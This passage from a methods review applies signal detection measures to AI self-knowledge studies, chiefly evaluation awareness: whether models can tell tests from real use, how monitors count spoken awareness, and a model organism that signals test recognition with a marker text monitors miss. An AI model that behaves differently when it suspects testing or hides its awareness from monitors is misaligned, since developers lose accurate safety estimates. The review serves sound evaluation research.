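In the equal-width model, raising detection from 20% to 95% by moving only the threshold would take a shift of about 2.5 standard deviations. If the false-alarm rate had been 0.1% before training, the same shift would raise it to about 27%, which the researchers could not have missed. For the false-alarm rate to be 0.1% or less after the shift, d' must already have been at least 4.7 before training. That seems unlikely, because removing the refusal direction from the same model raised false alarms to 7.3% and gave a d' of 1.8, though with weaker injections.

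The vector therefore probably increased sensitivity as well as lowering the threshold. A vector that is always present can increase sensitivity by changing how later layers respond to an injection. Comparing the AUROC of the difference between the "Yes" and "No" scores with and without the trained vector would show whether this happened.

Whatever the vector improved did not carry over to a related kind of self-knowledge. Macar and colleagues tested whether Gemma could tell its own replies from replies that someone else had inserted into the conversation. In this test, answering "not mine" counts as a yes.

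| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trained vector | 0.363 | 0.056 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| With the trained vector | 0.161 | 0.031 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The model detected fewer than half as many inserted replies as before. If d' had stayed the same, the stricter threshold alone would have cut the hit rate from 36% to about 27%, so the threshold and lower sensitivity each account for roughly half of the drop. Training on short, confident reports about injected thoughts seems to have made the model more likely to claim any reply as its own, and somewhat worse at distinguishing its own replies from inserted ones.

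## Asking a model whether it is being tested

Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness. A model with this ability might behave better in tests, and developers would then overestimate its safety. When researchers ask a model whether a conversation is a test, the hit rate is the share of tests it calls tests, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real conversations it calls tests.

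*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured evaluation awareness in 12 models from 2025 and early 2026. A model acting as judge read 746 transcripts, 413 from 29 benchmarks and 333 from real use, mostly coding sessions and chatbot conversations that users had shared. The judge answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the interaction came from a benchmark or a production setting. The transcript's score, P(eval), was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

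AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation. It ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, which corresponds to a d' between 1.0 and 1.7 under the equal-width model. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models.

Li and colleagues build on an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, which they describe as 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. By their account, the best of the nine models tested on it reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks, where a model works with tools over many steps. Li and colleagues kept the benchmark's basic method but changed how they chose the questions and the real conversations.

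### Rates on tests and rates on real use

On a selection of the benchmarks, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average P(eval) above 0.83. This alone doesn't show reliable recognition, because a judge that calls everything a test would score 1.00. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, six models judged only real coding sessions, and their average P(eval) was about 0.5. The two experiments used different questions and partly different judges, so the comparison is loose. If we treat the two figures as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, d' would be about 1 and c about −0.5, a clear lean towards "test".

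OpenAI has published the hit rate and false-alarm rate for one of its models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts in a fresh conversation. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of test transcripts as evaluations, depending on the kind of test, but only 5.38% of ChatGPT conversations. These rates give a d' of at least 3.9.

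A d' of 3.9 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.997. In *EvalDetectBench*, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.83. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 between these two models, so most of the gap must come from differences in the transcripts and questions. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 relied largely on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Ordinary ChatGPT conversations rarely have these signs. The real-use transcripts in *EvalDetectBench* include many coding sessions and some prompts that people wrote to provoke bad behaviour, which are easier to mistake for tests.

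Some false alarms may not be errors. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 called evaluations came from users who were informally trying out the model's abilities. Others involved school assignments.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models gave a probability of 15% to 55% that they were being evaluated even when the system prompt said they were deployed. The paper suggests that models may have an innate evaluation awareness, but a general bias towards answering "evaluation" would produce the same numbers. The numbers also cannot serve as a false-alarm rate, because the conversations were part of an experiment and "evaluation" was the right answer.

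### When a push towards "evaluation" cancels out

Asking a model whether a conversation is an evaluation may itself make it more likely to answer yes. Li and colleagues chose AUROC mainly for this reason, because AUROC stays the same if the question raises every transcript's score equally.

They accept that this defence is partial, because the question may shift the evidence more on some transcripts than on others. For example, a model might have a d' of 2 and an AUROC of 0.92. If the question adds one standard deviation to the evidence for "test", but only in the half of the real conversations that look a little like exercises, AUROC falls to 0.84. If it adds the same amount only in the tests, AUROC rises to 0.98.

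In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found evidence that such pushes are often uneven. They added a statement to the prompt that the model was being tested, and had 35 open models classify 500 chat transcripts. If the statement had pushed every transcript equally, AUROC would not have changed. It fell in 21 models, by as much as 0.10 in Phi-4, and rose in others, by as much as 0.08 in Llama 3.2 3B. Many of the smaller changes could be noise, but the largest are probably not.

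The defence also depends on finely graded scores. In *EvalDetectBench*, five yes-or-no answers allow only six scores. If a judge is strongly biased towards answering "test", many real conversations reach the top score and tie with the tests, even if the judge found the tests slightly more test-like. This seems likely for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose lowest average on any question and benchmark was 0.90. Asking several questions reduces this problem only if their thresholds differ.

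### Who wrote the real conversations

To test whether the verdict depends on which model wrote the transcript, Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions from the same six models, with about 50 sessions for each pairing. Because the sessions were real, every "evaluation" verdict was a false alarm. All the judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most realistic, with an average P(eval) 0.155 lower than for the other models' sessions.

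The model that wrote the session accounted for 11.25% of the variance in P(eval). The judge accounted for 27%, which reflects how readily each judge labels real sessions as tests. That general readiness has little effect on a judge's own AUROC, but the writer still affects it. Judges will look more sensitive on a benchmark with many real sessions by Claude than on one with many by GPT models, and Li and colleagues report that the mix can change the judges' ranking.

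A follow-up experiment showed that the difference comes mainly from the way models write. Each conversation had only two messages, and the judges saw a user's opening request followed by either the original model's reply or one of their own.

| Source of the request | P(eval), original reply | P(eval), judge's own reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 sessions | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 sessions | 0.72 | 0.41 |

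The Claude conversations looked the most realistic of the six sets with their original replies, but the most like tests after the judges replaced those replies. Something about Claude's replies, rather than its users' requests, makes the conversations seem real.

Regenerating only the last part of a conversation did not solve the problem. When the judge rewrote the last one to nine messages, the original writer still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variance. Li and colleagues therefore recommend real conversations written by models from the judge's own family.

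Where such conversations are scarce, they rescale the real-use scores in each group (chats by OpenAI models, for example) to match the scores the judge gives its own model family, then mix 10% of the rescaled score with 90% of the original. This raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 and brought it closer to the value for own-family conversations alone.

Part of that gain may come from breaking ties. A tie between a test and a real conversation counts as half a success. The adjustment changes only the real-use scores, and lowering the real conversation's score by any amount turns the tie into a full success. Consistent with this explanation, the ranking of six judges moved closer to the own-family ranking as soon as the weight of the rescaled score reached 5%, then hardly changed up to 45%. Applying the same small adjustments to randomly chosen groups would show how much of the gain is an artefact.

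### Which question the judge answers

Needham and colleagues picked five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and asked every model those five. Li and colleagues instead used a fifth of the transcripts to search a pool of 20 questions for the best set for each judge. This raised AUROC by up to 0.08 over the fixed set, although three of six judges gained nothing. For a judge with an AUROC of 0.80, a gain of 0.08 raises d' from about 1.2 to 1.7. That increase is more than half the difference between the best and worst models in the benchmark.

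The wording of the question can move a judge's answers from one extreme to the other. GPT-5.4 judged the same transcripts of software tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench under two wordings. It almost never classified them as tests when asked whether the aim was to accomplish a practical task or to measure the model's performance, but it classified nearly all of them as tests when asked whether the interaction came from a benchmark or a production setting.

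The first wording gave almost no hits on these tasks, but it could still be useful if it gave even fewer false alarms. The search included it in GPT-5.4's best set. A hit rate from a single question is therefore weak evidence of what a model can recognise.

Judges also disagree about what counts as evidence. One benchmark task asked for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and mentioned that someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro classified it as a test, citing the grading as decisive evidence. GPT-5.4 classified it as practical on the grounds that real work also includes review.

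These figures are valid only if the judge answers honestly. Li and colleagues say that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested whether it does. A model that hid its awareness would look insensitive, or merely reluctant to say "test", and no choice of score would show that it was hiding anything.

### Crossing format and purpose

Benchmarks are recognisable by their numbered options, terse instructions and set answer formats. A model that responds only to these features will correctly classify most tests and most real conversations without identifying the purpose of either.

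Nayan and colleagues examined this in open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On ordinary chat transcripts, 24 of 37 models were significantly better than chance. The best, Qwen3 14B, had an AUROC of 0.71. Post-training made more difference than size. Within a model family, the versions trained to follow instructions scored 0.05 to 0.17 higher than the base versions.

The researchers then used 5,733 prompts from a dataset by Devbunova. The dataset varies format and purpose separately, so it includes real-use prompts that look like benchmark items and test prompts that look casual.

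| Model | AUROC, ordinary transcripts | AUROC, format and purpose crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.64 | 0.49 |

When prompts looked like benchmark items, both models correctly identified more than 90% of the tests but almost none of the real-use prompts, so their hit rate was above 0.9 and their false-alarm rate was close to 1.

An ordinary AUROC counts a model's response to a prompt's format as sensitivity to its purpose. Suppose a model labels 95% of benchmark-formatted prompts and 10% of casual ones as tests, whatever their purpose. Its AUROC then depends on how closely format correlates with purpose in the test set.

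| Test set | H | F | d' | AUROC from yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tests formatted, all real use casual | 0.95 | 0.10 | 2.9 | 0.93 |
| 70% of tests formatted, 30% of real use | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Half of each formatted | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.50 |

The second row is close to Gemma's and Llama's scores on ordinary transcripts. Neither AUROC nor d' can show which clue the model used, as with trivia questions that look hard.

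Across all the models, scores on ordinary transcripts did not predict scores on the crossed set (correlation −0.18, not significant). Gemma 3 1B, one of the smallest models, did best on the crossed set, with an AUROC of 0.62. But it was right only 42% of the time at the standard cut-off, so that cut-off was badly placed for the crossed set.

Some models scored below chance, down to an AUROC of 0.33 for Phi-4-mini. A model could score below 0.5 without reversing the concepts of test and real use, if it took benchmark formatting as a sign of a test and such formatting were more common among the real-use prompts than among the tests. Because the set contains unequal numbers of each kind of prompt, reporting each combination of format and purpose separately would be safer than reporting a single AUROC.

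Format is a legitimate clue that a question is a test when most tests share the same format. A model that behaves well whenever it sees an exam-style question will behave well on most current benchmarks, whether or not it understands their purpose. The difference between recognizing the format and understanding the purpose matters more for tests that imitate real use, because a model that relies on format will not recognize them as tests.

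### Tests built from real use

The UK AI Security Institute tried to remove the clues instead. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) recorded the institute's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and summarised the tasks. They then ran the same tasks in a simulated environment, where another model played the user and made up the tool results. The models under test saw one real and one simulated transcript in random order and had to identify which was the test.

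Most models did worse than chance in this forced choice. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.4.

The models did much better when the simulated tasks gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. In their reasoning, they often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject of the task. Souly and colleagues distinguish awareness prompted by clues in the environment, such as an implausible tool result, from awareness prompted by the task. Their simulation seems to have removed most of the clues in the environment but not those in the task.

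The study does not include real use with equally sensitive tasks. If a model became just as suspicious when a real researcher asked for help with such work, that would be a false alarm, and the apparent sensitivity on sabotage tasks would shrink. Souly and colleagues argue that if the tasks are the same in testing and real use, suspicion caused by the task should arise in both, and the test still represents real use reasonably well.

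Williams and colleagues built tests from real ChatGPT conversations by keeping each one up to a user's message and having a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 rarely treated these conversations as tests. On three measures of evaluation awareness, its rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

Coding sessions depend on files and outside services, so another model had to simulate the results of tool calls. Williams and colleagues checked the simulation with a forced choice in which GPT-5.4 tried to tell a real ending of a session from a simulated one. GPT-5.4 was right 88% of the time with a basic simulator. Its accuracy fell to 50.5% when the simulator had access to the original session, the code, past tool results and read-only network services. Its sensitivity (d') fell from 1.7 to almost 0.

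### Unprompted remarks about being tested

Models sometimes say, without being asked, that a situation looks like a test, usually in the reasoning they write before answering. Researchers call this verbalised evaluation awareness and report how often it happens. This method avoids suggesting the idea to the model through a question, but the rate depends both on how often the model recognises a test and on how readily it says so.

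Most published figures for how often models remark on being tested cover only tests. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the safety report published with the model) reports that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports rates between 12.6% and 51.8% in open reasoning models on safety benchmarks. In OLMo 3, the rate was much higher after reinforcement learning than after the two earlier stages of post-training.

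Knowing how often a model remarks on being tested in real use would help explain such increases. Suppose that before training it did so in 20% of tests and 0.02% of real conversations, which gives a d' of 2.7. If training then lowered only its threshold for making the remark, and the rate in tests rose to 80%, the rate in real conversations would rise to about 3%, which a developer would almost certainly notice. If the rate in real conversations stayed at 0.02% instead, sensitivity must have increased.

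OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 include real use. The table compares GPT-5.2's answers to a direct question with two things a monitoring model looked for in its reasoning: explicit statements that it was being evaluated, and "metagaming", or reasoning about how it was being overseen. The ranges cover two groups of alignment tests, except in the top row, which covers every kind of test.

| Sign of awareness in GPT-5.2 | Tests | Real use | d' | c |
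|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "evaluation" when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% | 3.9 or more | −0.3 or lower |
| Reasons about oversight | 62–76% | 0.12% | 3.3–3.7 | 1.2–1.4 |
| States that this is an evaluation | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% | 1.3–3.0 | 2.1–2.9 |

The model rarely said explicitly that it was being tested, even in tests that it almost always recognised when asked. The large values of c in the bottom row indicate a very strict threshold for saying so. The values of d' are less certain, because they depend on the far tail of the normal curve, and the direct question went to a separate copy of the model that could read the whole transcript.

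The monitor's threshold also affects the 0.018% figure. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000 real conversations, those errors would account for more than half of it. In a separate tally in the same paper, explicit statements fell from 10.3 per 100,000 turns of real use for GPT-5.2 to 2.2 for GPT-5.4. That could mean fewer false suspicions or a stricter threshold for voicing them.

Claude models provide a clearer example of the difference between how often a model mentions being tested and how well it recognises tests. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, the pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. But when asked to pick out the tests, Opus was as accurate as Sonnet or 2 to 3 percentage points better. Opus's lower rate of remarks is therefore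 poor evidence that it recognises fewer tests.

The count included passing mentions, after which a model often carried on as if the situation were real. GPT-5 made no such remarks, but the researchers could not see its full reasoning. When a model's reasoning is hidden, a rate of zero is almost no evidence about whether the model recognized the test.

These rates already affect decisions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an Anthropic system card in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. A high rate in tests is a good reason for caution, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate is only a weak reason for confidence.

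Different methods can therefore give opposite impressions of the same model. Li and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which black-box methods (those that use only a model's inputs and outputs) disagreed on the transcripts of Needham and colleagues. Some disagreement is expected even if the methods all rely on the same underlying recognition, because a direct question and a search for spontaneous remarks set very different thresholds. Reporting each method's hits and false alarms on the same transcripts would show how much disagreement remains after accounting for the thresholds.

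### Internal probes and spoken awareness

A probe reads a model's activations directly, so it avoids the model's threshold for speaking. Heidari and colleagues built one for each of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they said the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator, and took the average difference in activations as a direction. They then tested whether this direction separated real chats from items in MASK, an honesty benchmark.

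At the best layer, AUROC was above 0.7 in every model. The matched pairs make it less likely that the direction represents only format. But the chats and benchmark items still differed in topic, style and length, so the test of the probe has the same weakness as ordinary transcripts.

The models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 responses to MASK items from each model and had GPT-5.4 score them from 0 (no awareness) to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0, and almost all the rest scored 1, for weak or ambiguous signs. The probe's score for a prompt correlated only weakly with the score for the response (below 0.19 in all six models). In four of the models, random directions did at least as well as the probe.

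This is good evidence that the probe cannot predict which responses will contain a remark. It is weaker evidence that recognizing a test and remarking on it are unrelated, because remarks were rare. In OLMo 3 32B, 6.1% of responses scored above 0. Even if the probe separated those from the rest with a d' of 1, the correlation would be only about 0.2. In Nemotron 49B, where only 0.17% scored above 0, the same d' would give a correlation of about 0.04. Every prompt in this comparison was a test, so the comparison could not show whether models make such remarks more often in tests than in real use.

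The researchers told the scoring model to choose the lower score whenever it was unsure, which probably lowered the rates as well. Feng and colleagues, who used different benchmarks and a different scoring model, found remarks in at least 12.6% of responses from a closely related version of OLMo.

Adding the probe's direction to a model's activations made its outputs mention evaluation more often, by up to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale in Qwen3 8B, so the direction influences model outputs. But the researchers steered the models only on test prompts. If steering had the same effect in ordinary chats, it would have lowered the threshold without improving recognition, as the self-authorship direction did in Llama.

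Feng and colleagues identified neurons that were unusually active or inactive while a model wrote about being tested, and fixed 5,000 of them at their normal values. Remarks about being tested then appeared in at most 1.4% of responses. In QwQ-32B, the score from a probe for evaluation awareness also fell, even when the text stayed the same. The researchers take this as a sign that the internal signal had weakened, not just its expression.

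Two details make that less certain. The experiment measured the fall only on tests, and an equal fall on real conversations would leave the probe's AUROC unchanged. Disturbing the network also lowered the score when the neurons were chosen at random. On prompts alone, before any reasoning, fixing 30,000 of the selected neurons reduced the score by 1.98, while fixing 30,000 random neurons reduced it by 1.07.

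Format is a problem for probes too. Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations for a set of questions about whether the model was under its developers' oversight. The probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after rewording that lowered the model's own accuracy from 58% to 34%. They conclude that the rewording damaged the answer but left the internal representation intact. However, on the set that crosses format with purpose, a different kind of probe reached only 0.63 to 0.75 at the best layer of each of ten Gemma models, and 0.46 to 0.60 when averaged over all layers.

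The rewording also moved thresholds for answering yes. One version, which opened with a statement that the assistant was an AI undergoing testing, raised Gemma 3 12B's share of yes-answers by 77 percentage points. Hits rose by 66 points and false alarms by 89. The extra false alarms may not have been mistakes, since the prompt included that statement.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tries to separate recognising a test from talking about it. It trains a model to include a neutral marker in its reply whenever it recognises a test, without saying so in words. The marker has no prior connection with evaluation, so a monitor that reads the text for signs of awareness will not detect it, but the researchers know what it means. A model could still learn to produce the marker too readily or too rarely, so the marker's rate in real conversations matters as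 much as its rate in tests.

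## How often the two are mixed, and which designs separate them

Several of the studies discussed so far report hits but not false alarms, or report only a score that combines the two. To find out how common this is, someone would have to count how many papers in a defined set do the same.

### Counts of published metrics

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest existing count of how often sensitivity and response bias are mixed. It surveys 159 papers that propose ways of scoring a language model's uncertainty. Of these, 146 tested the score against whether the model's answers were correct, and 81 of the 146 (55%) reported only ranking metrics, such as AUROC. Papers in this field therefore tend to leave out the threshold rather than mix it with sensitivity. Accuracy and F1, which depend on a single threshold, seem to be less common. Of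 the 69 listed methods that use a model's internal activations, only eight report only metrics of this kind.

Some ranking metrics are less safe to use than others because they change with the base rate, as the area under the precision–recall curve does. Liang and colleagues also note that papers often present ranking results as calibration.

The survey drew on earlier reviews and recent proceedings of six conferences, and included only papers that proposed a new score. That rule leaves out most of the research on AI self-knowledge, which asks a model a question and counts the answers. Searches of recent preprints found no comparable count for yes-or-no self-reports or evaluation awareness.

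In a much smaller review, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) read developers' own technical reports or model cards for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None reported calibration, although the earlier GPT-4 report did. They call the review an illustration, not a complete survey, and it does not cover how often developers report sensitivity.

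### Twenty studies rescored

The table lists 20 of the studies discussed so far, grouped by the score each claim is based on. "Holds" means response bias does not explain the claim away, though the claim may still fail for another reason, such as a cue in the text. The last column shows whether readers can calculate any missing hit or false-alarm rates from the published numbers.

| Score | Study | Claim | After rescoring | Missing rates recoverable? |
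|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits only | Kadotani and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning improves error detection | Holds in part | Yes, for two of three models |
| Accuracy | Kamat and colleagues | Models cannot judge their own answers | Holds in part | Yes, roughly |
| F1 | POPE | Some image models are much worse than others at judging which objects are present | Holds in part | Yes |
| Accuracy, F1 | Bai and colleagues | Models fail to recognise their own texts | Undecided | In part |
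| Hits and false alarms | Lindsey | Claude Opus models detect injected concepts | Undecided | No |
| Hits and false alarms | Lederman and Mahowald | Models detect an injection but not its content | Holds in part | None missing |
| Hits and false alarms | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | A model can detect an earlier injection | Holds in part | None missing |
| Hits and false alarms | Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.2 recognises most tests when asked | Holds | None missing |
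| AUROC | Li and colleagues | Models can tell tests from real use | Holds | In part |
| AUROC | Nayan and colleagues | Open models rely on a prompt's format | Holds | In part |
| d', AUROC | Park and colleagues | Training improves self-knowledge | Holds | Yes |
| d', c | Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma can detect its own errors | Holds | None missing |
| d', meta-d' | Servajean and Servajean | Confidence reflects only some of the evidence | Holds | None missing |
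| AUROC, d_a, c | Cacioli | Temperature changes both sensitivity and threshold | Holds in part | None missing |
| d', c | Ranjan and colleagues | Models differ in their criterion for claiming a word | Undecided | None missing |
| Ratio of d' values | Dai and Wang | A 0–20 scale improves confidence ratings | Undecided | No |
| Forced choice | Panickssery and colleagues | GPT-4 recognises its own summaries | Holds in part | In part |
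| Forced choice | St. Amand and colleagues | Models recognise their texts better in pairs | Holds in part | No |
| Forced choice | Hahami and colleagues | Llama can locate an injection | Holds | None missing |
| Forced choice | Souly and colleagues | Models barely tell simulated tests from real use | Holds | None missing |

This tally covers only selected studies, so it is not an estimate for the field. Several were chosen because their scores make instructive examples, which probably raises the share with problems.

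Eight claims hold, eight hold in part and four are undecided. The undecided claims have not been refuted. For example, the models that Bai and colleagues tested may well recognise their own writing a little.

None of the four claims based on hits, accuracy or F1 held unchanged. Of the six claims based on d' or a related measure, only three hold. In the study by Ranjan and colleagues, for example, a perfect hit rate could reflect either sensitivity or response bias. The basic false-alarm rates in the three injection studies also don't capture any bias towards answering yes that the injection itself causes.

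Eleven of the 20 studies left out rates that a reader would need. For four of them, a reader can calculate the missing rates from the published numbers, at least for most models. The other seven do not publish the data needed to do this.

### Items worded in opposite directions

A personality questionnaire has no right answers, so there are no hits or false alarms to count. Psychologists separate the trait from response bias by wording some items so that agreeing indicates less of the trait. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", while a person who tends to agree with everything will agree with both.

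*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) applied this method to 56 chat models and to archived answers from 20,993 people. The questionnaire has 300 items on five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. About half of the items for each trait are reverse-worded, so agreement indicates less of the trait. The models received each item in a new conversation.

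The method assumes that each answer is a sum of four parts:

answer = m + k × (trait − m) + bias + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, and k is 1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse-worded one. The trait pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them the same way. The averages for the two kinds of item therefore give an estimate of each part:

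trait = m + ½ × (forward average − reverse average)

bias = ½ × (forward average + reverse average) − m

Suppose two respondents fill in the neuroticism items on a five-point scale, whose midpoint m is 3. The first averages 4.2 on forward items and 1.8 on reverse-worded ones, which gives a trait score of 4.2 and a bias of 0. The second averages 4.2 and 3.8, which gives a trait score of 3.2 and a bias of 1. A questionnaire with only forward items would give both a score of 4.2.

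Meyer and colleagues correlated respondents' forward and reverse averages to find out why respondents differ. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages have low reverse averages, and the correlation r is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, r is positive. When trait and bias are independent, the share of the differences that comes from bias is (1 + r) ÷ 2.

| Respondents | Correlation, range over five traits | Share due to bias |
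|---|---|---|
| 20,993 people | −0.82 to −0.69 | 9–16% |
| 56 models | 0.61 to 0.81 | 81–90% |
| 51 models, without five that gave every item the same answer | 0.55 to 0.74 | 78–87% |

These shares describe differences between models, not the composition of any one model's answers. If developers trained all models towards the same personality, the models would hardly differ in the trait, so bias would account for most of the differences between them even if each model's personality were stable. But Meyer and colleagues found that the models' trait estimates cluster near the midpoint of the scale, which a strong shared personality would not produce.

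The shares also mostly describe open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, which make up 46 of the 56 models. The ten proprietary models had less bias. Their bias matched the typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large as the typical person's on openness and extraversion. Some models tended to agree and others to disagree, so a general tendency to please does not explain the bias.

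Bias can make a questionnaire look reliable, because it moves the answers to all the items together. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks with different proportions of reverse-worded items, including gambling tasks in which the risky option was sometimes A and sometimes B. The closer a scale or task was to an even balance, the less consistent the models' answers to its items were (a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people). Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of consistency, was between 0.85 and 0.96 on the one-sided scales and tasks, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait, but consistency fell to around zero on the balanced ones.

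The same method works for yes-or-no questions about self-knowledge. A researcher can ask both "Is your answer right?" and "Is your answer wrong?" and combine the results to cancel a model's preference for the word "yes". This does not remove a preference for a particular meaning, such as a tendency to endorse its own answers under either wording.

### What each design removes, leaves and costs

| Design | Removes | Leaves | Costs |
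|---|---|---|---|
| No-signal trials | A constant lean towards yes | A push towards yes that comes with the signal | Hundreds of extra trials if false alarms are rare |
| Control questions under the same manipulation | A push that is equal for all questions | A push that depends on the question | A second set of trials, and ideally access to logits |
| Opposite wording | A preference for one word or one end of the scale | A preference for one meaning, and a pull towards uncertainty | Twice as many questions, with matched meanings |
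| Forced choice with rotated positions | Readiness to say yes, and a constant preference for a position | Choosing the odd or better item for the wrong reason | One trial for each position |
| Graded scores with AUROC | The effect of where the threshold lies | Uneven pushes, and misleading cues | Token probabilities or repeated questions |
| Crossed confounds | The cues that the researcher varies | All other cues | A set of cases for every combination |
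| Behaviour in place of self-report | Habits of self-description | The threshold for acting, and cues in the task | Many samples and, for open-ended behaviour, human raters |

The first two designs deal with different kinds of bias, so a study of injected concepts needs both. On the control questions, the model should start about as close to changing its answer as it does on the main question. Opposite wording can fail in such a study because a pull towards uncertainty makes the model less likely to give its default answer to either version of the question.

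Forced choice avoids the threshold for answering yes, and rotating the options controls for position bias, but rotation requires more runs as the number of positions grows. Hahami and colleagues needed ten runs for each set of ten sentences.

When a model's token probabilities are available, graded scores are the easiest improvement because they come from the same trials. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark in which models choose to keep or withdraw their answers, warns that this choice may measure response style as much as self-monitoring. The planned remedy is to ask models for graded confidence.

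A graded score can also be uninformative. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) found that some models' confidence signals carry little or no information about which of their answers are correct. It recommends checking for this before interpreting the signals, just as clinical psychologists first check questionnaires for careless or distorted answers.

Researchers can identify which cue a model used by crossing the cues (testing every combination), but not by using AUROC or forced choice. Crossing takes many measurements, because each added cue multiplies the number of combinations. Li and colleagues' comparison of six judges and six writers, for example, took roughly 1,800 scores. Singh and colleagues made either the prompt or the model's activations abnormal. They argue that even a model's private access to its own activations would not establish introspection in the strong sense, because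 the model could react to an irregularity without representing it as a state of its own.

Testing behaviour instead of self-report changes what the test measures, and a model's behaviour can differ widely from its self-report. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits that matter in chatbots, such as refusing too often or adding unrequested disclaimers. About half of the direct statements were reverse-worded. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and their answers formed five consistent factors. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same five factors.

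The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded. Noise in the ratings can't explain the low correlation, since the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Only wordiness showed a moderate correlation (0.40), and that estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

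Balanced wording therefore does not make self-reports accurate. It may not have removed all the bias here either, because Contreras aligned the items by the sign of their factor loadings. If an item and its reverse-worded counterpart loaded in the same direction, the factor would partly measure a tendency to agree but still look consistent.

Collecting the human ratings took substantial extra work, and the 906 ratings gave a median of only 37 per model. Using language models as judges would have been cheaper but misleading on responsiveness, where self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings but at 0.18 with people's. Behaviour also has its own thresholds. In Ackerman's game, for example, some models hardly ever delegated.

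### How many no-signal trials are enough

Several injection studies report that a model never claimed to detect an injected thought when there was none. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of trials. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 30 trials, that chance is about 4% if the true rate is 10%, but 21% if the true rate is 5%, so seeing none in 30 trials doesn't rule out a 5% rate.

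Setting the chance at 5% gives the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

highest compatible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials, this is close to 3 ÷ n. The table's last column shows the d' at that rate for a model with a 54% hit rate, the average Lederman and Mahowald found for Qwen3-235B at its best layer.

| Trials without a false alarm | Highest compatible rate | d' at that rate |
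|---|---|---|
| 30 (Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen) | 9.5% | 1.4 |
| 50 (Lederman and Mahowald, Llama) | 5.8% | 1.7 |
| 100 (Lindsey) | 3.0% | 2.0 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.4 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3.2 |

Thirty trials are enough to show that Qwen says yes more often with an injection (54%) than without one (9.5%), because the gap is so large, but too few to support a claim of zero false positives or to determine whether d' is nearer to 1.4 or 3.

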